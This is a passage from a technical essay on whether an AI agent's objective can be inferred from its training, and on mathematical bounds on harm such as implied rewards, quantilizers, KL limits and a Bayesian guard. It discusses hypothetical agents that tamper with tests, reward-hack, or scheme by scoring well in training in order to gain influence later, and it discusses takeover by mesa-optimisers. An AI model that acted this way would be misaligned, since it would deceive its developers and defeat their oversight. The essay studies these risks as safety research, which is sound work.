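where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the quantity to be maximised into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Ideal training thus takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales.

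Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this equation round:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

This is the implied reward. Suppose the developer with the broken dates asks a model what to do about the test that wrongly requires her function to accept 31 April. The reference model recommends reporting the test half the time and accepting the date half the time. After tuning, the model recommends reporting it with probability 0.9 and accepting the date with probability 0.1. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels when she compares them. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the implied rewards differ by

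$$0.1\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}-0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.1\ln 9\approx 0.22.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the rewards of the two answers differ by 0.22, and if $\beta$ is 1, they differ by 2.2. Rafailov and colleagues link rewards to human judgements with the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge prefers the first answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. With a difference of 0.22, judges prefer reporting the test 55% of the time, and with a difference of 2.2, they prefer it 90% of the time. Someone who has both models but does not know $\beta$ can't tell whether the judges were nearly indifferent or quite sure.

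The implied reward also depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference model had recommended reporting the test 99% of the time, the same tuned model would have an implied reward that favours accepting 31 April by 0.24 when $\beta$ is 0.1, even though it would still recommend reporting nine times in ten. The implied reward describes the direction in which tuning moved the model, which can differ from what the model usually does.

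The implied reward also doesn't have to match the reward that the developers used. If they had given reporting a reward 0.5 higher, ideal training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would have brought the probability of reporting to 99.3%. If training stopped at 90% instead, the implied difference in reward would be 0.22, because 90% would be optimal for that difference.

### From whole responses to single tokens

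An agent can do damage with a command a few tokens long, so a single number for a whole response is rather coarse. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the calculation to single tokens. They treat the text so far as the state $s_t$ and the next token as the action $a_t$, and adding the token produces the next state. For a model that is optimal under the KL penalty, they find

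$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

$V(s)$ is the value of a stretch of unfinished text, roughly the reward the model can still expect from there, adjusted for the penalty. Tuning can therefore make a token likelier either because the token itself is rewarded or because it leads to text that can bring more reward. The word "However" might bring no reward itself and still become common in answers that go on to report a bad test. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is optimal for some reward function on tokens, and add that this function may not be smooth or well behaved.

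Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, arrive at a similar result from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single number, the energy, and makes responses with lower energy likelier. If $R$ is the energy with its sign reversed, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')}.$$

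Their paper gives a one-to-one mapping between the scores a next-token model uses to pick each token and the per-token rewards that add up to $R$. A token's score has to account for what can follow it as well as its own reward. Suppose only three complete answers are possible, all with the same energy, and two begin with "The" while one begins with "A". The energy-based model gives each answer a third of the probability, so the matching next-token model has to begin with "The" two times in three. Its score for "The" is higher by $\log 2$, even though both words earn the same reward, because "The" leaves two possible answers and "A" leaves only one.

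The ideal next-token predictor already takes later tokens into account, which undercuts the argument that a system trained to predict one token at a time cannot look ahead. Blondel and colleagues suggest that models fail to plan because that ideal is hard to reach. They tested the theory on tiny synthetic models, for which they could compute every sum exactly, and found that both kinds of model reached the same loss. This result supports the algebra but is weak evidence about how far ahead a large commercial model looks.

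The mapping is exact only if the functions can take any values, like entries in a lookup table. For real networks, the paper bounds the KL divergence between the two models by $2T$ times the largest error in any token score, where $T$ is the maximum length of a response. With 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats. A divergence that large would allow one model to always write an answer to which the other gives a probability of about two in a billion. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

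### Why the implied reward does not yet give a bound

Taking logarithms of the energy formula gives $R(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+A(x)$, where $A(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Apart from that term, the energy is the model's log probability with the sign reversed. An engineer who finds that a text has low energy therefore learns only that the model is likely to write it, which she could have learned from the probability itself. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes next-token models as giving up the global energy. This is compatible with what Blondel and colleagues prove, because the energy function follows from the probabilities even though no component of the network is dedicated to computing it. In LeCun's design, the cost module computes it.

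She can calculate $R$ for any particular text with little computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, the conversion takes about five million token scores. The reverse conversion, from an energy function to next-token probabilities, requires summing over every possible continuation, and there are around $10^{470}$ of them. A bound on harm needs a sum of this kind, because it has to cover every harmful response the model might write, including those nobody has thought of.

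A more basic problem is that the implied reward depends on text, while the tank's cost function depends on the water level. Suppose an agent writes a command that deletes a folder. The command is harmless on a disposable copy of a project, but on a company's server it might erase the only record of its customers. If the preceding text is the same in both cases, the command's implied reward is also the same. To turn the implied reward into a cost function over world states, the engineer would need a model of how each piece of text affects each machine and each reader, which is the part of the tank proof she already lacked for the agent.

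The term that depends only on the prompt is also a problem. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by such a term, because they lead to the same preferences between responses and the same optimal policy. This is convenient for training, but it means the implied reward can't be used to compare one prompt with another. It can rank two answers to a prompt that contains a password, but it can't show whether the model would be better off with the password than without it. The argument that many different goals favour acquiring resources depends on that kind of comparison.

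### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sought to characterise every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and named degeneracy, where many reward functions fit the same policy, as a key issue. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal, so zero is always a possible answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

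A policy that mixes its actions reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best action, because the proportions show how much better one action is than another. The figure of 0.22 was calculated this way from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Even so, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a mixed policy of this kind determines its reward only up to two kinds of change.

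One of them, potential shaping, adds points when the agent enters a state and takes them back when it leaves. In a task without discounting, the new reward is

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for any function $\Phi$ that is zero at the end of the task. Imagine a coding agent that earns one point for working code. Another reward function pays the same point, but also pays five points when the agent opens the grader's source file and deducts five when it moves on. The two produce identical behaviour, since the extra points always cancel. An engineer who calculated the second function might conclude that the agent loves reading graders, and an engineer who calculated the first would see nothing of the kind.

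The other change matters more for safety. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the policy depends only on their average reward, so the rewards for individual outcomes can change as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a command succeeds half the time during training. Rewards of 1 for success and 1 for failure average 1, and so do rewards of 2 and 0. If the command succeeds nine times in ten after release, the averages become 1 and 1.8. An outcome that never happens in training can have any reward, so an agent's behaviour in a sandbox with no internet connection puts no limit on the reward it would attach to reaching the internet.

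Skalse and colleagues prove this as a theorem. If taking an action in a given state has different consequences in use than in training, then for any average reward one assigns to that state and action in the new setting, some reward function produces that average and still fits the training behaviour perfectly. The same holds for all such states and actions at once. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action, and there is less ambiguity if it can't. This assumption suits the present question because a cost over world states normally depends on the resulting state. The theorem covers small idealised environments that the agent observes fully, and there is little reason to expect the reward to be easier to identify in the messier ones where language-model agents work.

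The same paper explains why this ambiguity is often harmless. An engineer who wants a reward only to compute a good policy for the same environment can usually use any of the candidates. The ambiguity matters more to an engineer who wants a bound. She could measure what the agent does in the training environment, but she needs the objective for situations she hasn't measured, and the candidates disagree there.

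All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals, or at least bad at it in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, and prove that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. A coding agent that makes tests pass might want them to pass and plan well, or it might want them to fail and always choose the worst available action for that goal.

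Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second account is about as simple as the first, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. They also construct decompositions that are simpler than any sensible one, such as an agent that cares about nothing and has a planner that produces its observed behaviour regardless. Their argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" computer language, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable". Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that observation has to be supplemented by assumptions about the planner. The implied reward relies on one such assumption, that the model is exactly optimal for its reward for a known $\beta$.

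If two accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, an engineer who wants to limit that behaviour does not need to choose between them. The choice matters once the agent changes. If its developers improve its planning, the first account predicts that it will pass more tests, while the second predicts that it will make them fail, because its planner will no longer get everything backwards. Developers who release a new model every few months constantly make this kind of extrapolation.

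### What a policy does reveal about the world

The prospects are better for another ingredient of the engineer's analysis. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that someone can extract this knowledge from its policy alone. They consider an agent that accepts a goal made up of as many as $n$ steps and achieves it with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ is the estimate extracted from the policy, then

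$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that" and records which of the two it pursues. For example, one could let the agent aim for either at most 20 successes in 50 tries of an action or more than 20, and then vary the threshold. A competent agent changes its choice when the threshold is near the number of successes it should expect, which reveals the action's probability of success.

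For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent that handles goals of 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as the best one, the error is still at most about 0.14. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.006, so the estimate might be zero or about seven times the true value. Engineers who want to rule out disasters care most about rare events, but the theorem does not guarantee that a very capable agent has learned their probabilities.

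Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as goals got longer. They prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities. The main theorem applies only to environments that the agent observes fully. It shows that the agent's policy contains information about those probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

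The extracted model describes the environment, and the goal is an input to the method. The paper compares this method with two older problems. Planning takes a world model and a goal and finds a policy, inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and looks for the goal, and the new method takes a policy and a goal and finds the world model. An engineer who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model. The paper also notes that one can assign a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random, so the existence of such a function is not evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal.

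### Whether training supplies a goal at all

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that next-token prediction is not a goal in any substantial sense, because a predictor does not influence the tokens it predicts. Sutton holds that intelligence involves achieving goals in the world, and that a system without a goal has no standard by which one action is better than another.

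Sutton's objection is accurate about the prediction loss, but an agent trained on outcome rewards influences the outcomes it is scored on, so it meets the condition he found missing. He could reply that the agent stops receiving rewards when its developers release it, and he puts great weight on learning from experience during use. But that objection would be about when the agent learns, and a chess program can still play to win after its weights stop changing.

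Srivastava and Aggarwal express the opposite view, which is common among engineers, when they write that reinforcement learning enables a model to "internalize complex objectives" such as helpfulness. The formula for the ideal policy gives a reason to be careful with that phrase, even when training works perfectly. Suppose that the reward is 1 if the developer's tests pass and 0 if they fail, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose also that the reference model rarely succeeds, and that it sometimes does so by tampering with the tests. Training multiplies the probability of every success by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and then rescales:

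| Result of the attempt | Reference model | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.9% | 89.6% |
| Tests pass through tampering | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Tests fail | 99.0% | 0.4% |

Tampering has become a hundred times more common, but honest repairs are still nine times as common as tampering. Both get the same score, so the ratio comes from the reference model. The trained agent's implied reward is its training score plus a constant, so it is also the same for both. Anyone who used that reward alone to predict the agent would miss that the agent usually repairs the code. They would also need to know the reference model's habits, which came from text prediction and imitation.

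The calculation assumes that the environment always responds to the same commands in the same way and that training reaches its optimum. In a real run, chance affects whether training finds tricks that were too rare in the reference model to show up in any sample, and the argument about reward and goals starts from this fact.

### Turner on reward as a target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking policies, asks what a reward does to a network. In the simplest methods, the change to the weights after an attempt $\tau$ is

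$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where $A(\tau)$ measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The reward sets the size and direction of the change. The network does not have to receive it as an input or contain any representation of it. Turner argues that reward therefore strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and that an agent which values reward for its own sake is only one possible product, and not the default one. If no attempt ever touches the grader, no update strengthens a plan to touch it, even if the plan would have earned a perfect score.

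This explains how the training reward may differ from what the system maximises in use, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. The argument is less reassuring for language models than for earlier agents trained from scratch. A game-playing network that starts with no knowledge may never form the concept of a grader. A language model's training text covers unit tests, people who cheat on them and reinforcement learning, so the concept can appear in its reasoning before it has received any reward.

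Outcome training on many tasks may also favour something close to the score as a goal. The tasks might involve dates, a web server or a compiler, but in each one some check decides whether the agent succeeded. A habit of working out what the check requires is therefore useful on every task, while knowing the rules for leap years helps only occasionally. Turner's thesis is compatible with this, since he denies only that reward automatically becomes the target.

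### When the trained network searches for itself

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and note that its internal objective may differ from the training objective, as long as pursuing either one leads to much the same actions during training. They worry most about a mesa-optimiser whose search takes into account that it is in training, and which scores well so that training will leave its own objective alone.

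An agent that matched this description would have an objective function, and engineers would at least know what to look for inside it. Agents trained on outcome rewards partly match the description. Many of them search by writing out several possible repairs, comparing them and picking one. But the standard they use to compare repairs usually comes from the instructions and changes when the developer asks for something else. This suggests a general ability to search for ways to meet whatever goal is in the text, but leaves open whether the weights also contain a fixed objective. A network could also get high scores from a large collection of habits without searching, and then the definition wouldn't apply.

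The worry still applies to agents that do not meet the full definition. An agent that has learned to pass tests rather than repair code pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach, whether it does so by search or from habit.

### Selection among motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood Research, offers a way to compare these possibilities. It suggests predicting an agent's motives by asking which ones lead to behaviour that causes training to keep them. Several very different motives meet this condition. An agent may seek reward, or something closely tied to it. It may be a schemer, which pursues a long-term aim of its own and scores well in training to gain influence later. Or it may have a mix of drives that happens to produce well-rewarded behaviour in each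 context.

The ideal policy formula can be used to put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose that an agent begins each attempt as either an honest coder or a grader-pleaser, before it has seen the tests, and that it starts as a grader-pleaser 10% of the time. Both always succeed when the tests are right, but one task in 20 has a wrong test, like the one about 31 April, which only the grader-pleaser passes. The honest coder's average reward is then 0.95 and the grader-pleaser's is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the grader-pleaser by $e^{0.5}$, and its share rises from 10% to about 15%. If training pushes harder, with $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor is $e^5$ and the share reaches 94%, even though the same 5% of tasks are flawed.

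If the tests had been right in every task, the shares would have stayed at 90% and 10% however strong the selection was. The main limit of the selection model is that selection doesn't favor any one of several motives that score equally well. Which one results then depends on which the network was likely to have at the start or could learn most easily. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that such prior probabilities matter. If a schemer and an honest coder would get identical training scores, which one training produces depends almost entirely on this unknown prior, and a developer has no direct way to measure it.

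### The character that training selects

A research post from Anthropic, *The persona selection model* (2026), is in effect a proposal about that prior. A model trained to predict text learns to imitate a wide range of characters, because doing so helps it predict what real people and fictional characters write. On this account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. One would then predict what the agent will do in a new situation by asking what sort of person would have behaved as it did in training.

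This account leads to predictions that the others don't. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful engineer who tampers with tests one time in a hundred, and 1% to its being a cheat who tampers half the time. If training worked like Bayesian updating, rewarding a single case of tampering would raise the probability of the cheat to about 34%. Cheats also behave badly outside programming, so the effect could spread to tasks unrelated to tests. Now suppose the instructions had said tampering was acceptable in this exercise, and that a careful engineer would then also tamper half the time. The same reward would leave the probability of the cheat at 1%. The effect of training on the agent's character would thus depend on how the rewarded act looks in context, which a score for results doesn't record.

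The account is most persuasive for models trained relatively lightly after text prediction. Long training on outcomes can reward ways of working that no character in the training text displayed, such as running thousands of small experiments on a program. Anthropic's researchers leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains and whether the explanation will hold as this later training grows. An agent might also have a convincing character in conversation and a separate set of habits for passing tests, so that observing one would reveal little about the other.

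The accounts would predict different behaviour if the developer told her agent that nobody was going to run the tests, and the agent believed her. A reward-seeker would have little reason to finish the repair properly. A conscientious engineer would finish it anyway, and so might an agent with a patchwork of habits, because it has always finished the job in this kind of setting. A schemer's behaviour would depend on whether it thought careful work would still win her trust. Shoddy work would therefore be fairly strong evidence of reward-seeking, but careful work could still come from a conscientious engineer, a patchwork of habits or a schemer.

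## Mathematical bounds that do not need the agent's objective

A developer who can't tell a conscientious agent from a scheming one may still be able to limit what either does. The tank's designer limited the water level without considering the controller's objective, because she knew what the pump could do. Nobody knows that much about what a language-model agent can do, so theorists base their bounds on something else they might trust, such as a well-behaved earlier model or a cautious estimate of harm.

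### Sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer. It needs a score for ranking actions and a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take in the same position, weighted by how likely they are. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution, whereas a maximiser would take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Human researchers would almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on their actions would be unlikely to do it either, even if it scored highly.

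The bound follows from how the design samples. Actions in the best fraction become $1/q$ times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$, its new probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]}{q}.$$

If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a billion, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so at most one time in ten million. The proof does not use the score, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had chosen the score.

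The same reasoning limits the damage from a score that is too high. Suppose the score for a repair is out of 100, is never too low, and is 0.1 points too high on average for human programmers' repairs. With $q=0.01$, the scores for the quantilizer's repairs are at most 10 points too high on average. *Another view of quantilizers* presents this as an answer to Goodhart's law, because the score only has to be roughly right on average over ordinary actions, which is much easier to achieve than being right at the extremes.

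*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the score's errors going one way. If the score can overrate actions but can underrate them only to a limited degree, no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only imitating the base distribution keeps one. For example, one employee at a firm might occasionally cause a large loss while another quietly earns the money back. On average they do no harm, but a quantilizer might copy the first and leave out the second.

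Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In pinball, for example, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey had to train networks on a few hundred or a few thousand human attempts, and such networks only approximate the quantilizer in the theorem.

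Keeping the best of $n$ versions of a program, as in the earlier example about cheating on tests, gives a similar bound. The chance that a particular version appears among $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its usual probability, so picking the best can't make it more than $n$ times as likely. If one version in a thousand is a cheat, the bound reaches 100% at a thousand samples and no longer rules anything out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds, in tests on safety and summarisation, that best-of-$n$ selection comes close to the highest reward any method could reach at the same KL divergence from the original model. Limiting how much more likely each response can become therefore seems to reduce the reward only slightly.

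The bound weakens when an agent makes repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes each command separately with $q=0.01$ could make a harmful series of three commands a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the agent instead chooses among complete runs, the factor stays at 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of the method for multi-step decisions. Choosing among complete runs is practical for code, because a hundred attempts can run on separate copies of the project, but not for customer service, because an agent can't hold a hundred real conversations with the same customer and keep only the best one.

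The base distribution is the hardest part to supply. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that if a language model provides it, the guarantee is no longer relative to normal human behaviour. It also argues that quantilizing adds little capability compared with using a bigger model. The one-in-a-billion figure would also need justification, and confirming it by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion runs without a disaster. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

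### What a KL limit allows

Developers already keep language models close to a reference model by limiting or penalising KL divergence. This protection is considerably weaker than a quantilizer's, which caps how much likelier any single action can become. KL divergence is an average over actions, so a policy can stay within the limit while making a few actions far more likely.

Let $p$ be the probability of some event under the reference model and $P$ its probability under the tuned one. The tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model must be at least

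$$P\ln\frac{P}{p}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

If tuning makes the event certain, this comes to $\ln(1/p)$, which is only 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ is at most 4.6 nats from its base distribution. It can raise a one-in-a-billion risk to at most one in ten million, but another policy 4.6 nats from the same base distribution could raise that risk to about 25%.

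A small limit per token can also allow a large total. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to raise an event's probability from about one in $10^{43}$ to certainty.

A KL penalty can give a better bound than a KL limit when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ideal policy under the penalty then makes no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion response would stay below one in 45,000. The bound holds only for the ideal policy, and a developer can't assume that a training run has found it.

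### When extreme rewards are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL limit at least ensures that higher rewards mean better results. They write the training reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. As in Maier and colleagues' argument about Goodhart's law, the answer depends on whether $X$ has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error gets larger.

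Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million attempts. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, but its divergence from the reference model is only 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million gets the same gain from one such error in 100,000 attempts, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy may do no better than the reference model on $V$.

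With light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the reward a policy can reach. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly normally distributed, which implies light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original model and gain only 0.026 in reward. These results are reassuring for those two models, but the theorem concerns the error rather than the reward, and Kwa and colleagues concede that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

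According to the paper, a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The coding agent's reward is bounded because it is 1 for passing tests and 0 for failing them, so the agent can't gain an enormous reward from one absurd output. But this bound doesn't limit how much damage a passing program can do, because the damage isn't part of the reward.

### An imitator that cannot rule things out

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference model is trustworthy. In practice, it has usually been trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to a good imitator without staying close to the people it imitates.

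KL divergence depends on the order in which two distributions are compared. Training an imitator ensures that it gives reasonable probabilities to whatever people do, but not that it gives zero probability to what they never do. Suppose careful engineers never erase their backups, and the imitator gives erasing them a probability of one in a million. If an agent always erases them, its KL divergence from the imitator is 13.8 nats, while its divergence from the engineers is infinite.

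The paper's theorem shows that a careful imitator will leave such openings. It considers an ideal Bayesian imitator $\xi$, which weighs every computable theory of how people behave and gives shorter theories more weight. Take any theory that fits the data, and build a variant that agrees with it until some event $E$ happens for the first time and then pursues a high score. Since $E$ has never happened, the data can't tell the two theories apart. The variant needs only a slightly longer program, so the imitator must give it a corresponding share of its belief. An agent that switches to the variant's behaviour after $E$ therefore stays close to the imitator. In bits, each worth 0.69 nats, its divergence is at most about

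$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, $U$ is the score and $d$ is a constant for the planning code. The last term is the length of the shortest program that specifies the product of the target value $v$ and the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. If the total were 20 bits, the imitator would have to give the high-scoring behaviour a probability of about one in a million, even if no person had ever behaved that way. A real total could be much larger, and the theorem doesn't give the total for any actual model.

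Giving the imitator more data on human behaviour hardly helps. The total doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. A longer record does mean that an event must be more complex to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

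The researchers also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent derived from it learned to write the teacher's side. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence over a whole 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats, which is a stricter control than the usual per-token penalty.

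With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

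A limit of 10 nats on total divergence would allow behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000 to appear in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000, so they suspect the agent diverged more from people than from the model. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence over an agent's run instead of the divergence per token.

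A mute teacher is very different from an agent that escapes control, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. The experiment supports the claim that training amplifies simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour is simple enough to be amplified this way, and the argument about disaster depends heavily on that second claim.

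They propose a different imitator, one that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. If one plausible theory holds that engineers never erase backups, the imitator gives erasing them a probability of zero, and no agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can erase them. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the people it imitates. No one has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator, even approximately.

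### Whether pure imitation is safe

An agent that only samples from an imitator, without searching for reward, doesn't amplify the imitator's rare mistakes. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few people who gained it would let everyone die. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans very badly, and a more advanced imitator should imitate them better.

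The usual objection is that people plan, so an imitator that predicts them well may have to contain a planning subagent, which might have aims of its own. In one version, the subagent decides what the network should pay attention to and seizes more computers to make better predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a subagent's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of. A model of the world in which those choices also change the outside world would be more complicated without explaining the subagent's experience any better, so the subagent has no reason to adopt it.

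In another version, the network needs a planning routine to simulate people who plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that the routine produces a plan as a step towards a prediction, and nothing inside the network carries the plan out. The routine also has to reproduce human planning, which is good but a bit lazy.

In the most worrying version, the subagent is a mesa-optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues feared, which does well in training so that training won't change its aim. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it would come to believe in a future beyond the current computation. They also argue that during training it would only pass on the work of whichever part of the network does the imitating, so training should replace it with something simpler or put its weights to better use. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive.

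These replies make the takeover stories look unlikely for a pure imitator, though a language model could pick up the necessary beliefs from its training text. The bigger problem is that today's agents aren't pure imitators. An agent trained on outcome reward gets more reward if it models how its choices affect things outside the network, which undermines the replies about what a subagent could learn. The conclusion also covers only extinction. Human programmers sometimes delete the wrong folder or fake a test result, and a faithful imitator would too.

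### A cautious estimate of harm

Bengio's proposed guard checks the agent's actions without changing the agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the guard to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee blocks every action that any member considers too dangerous, it allows only actions that the correct member considers safe enough.

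The guard starts with a list of theories, each with a prior weight. Each theory predicts what the guard will observe and how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. As observations come in, the guard updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted them well gain weight. When the agent proposes an action, the guard sets aside theories with too little weight, takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

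Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and the guard has three theories left:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is a disposable copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another program still uses the folder | 8% | 1% |
| The folder holds the only customer records | 2% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.4%, so a guard that compared it with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. The proposed guard has a setting $\alpha$ and keeps a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all more likely ones. With $\alpha=0.05$, the guard drops the third theory, estimates the harm at 1% and allows the deletion. With $\alpha=0.01$, it keeps all three theories, estimates the harm at 60% and blocks the deletion.

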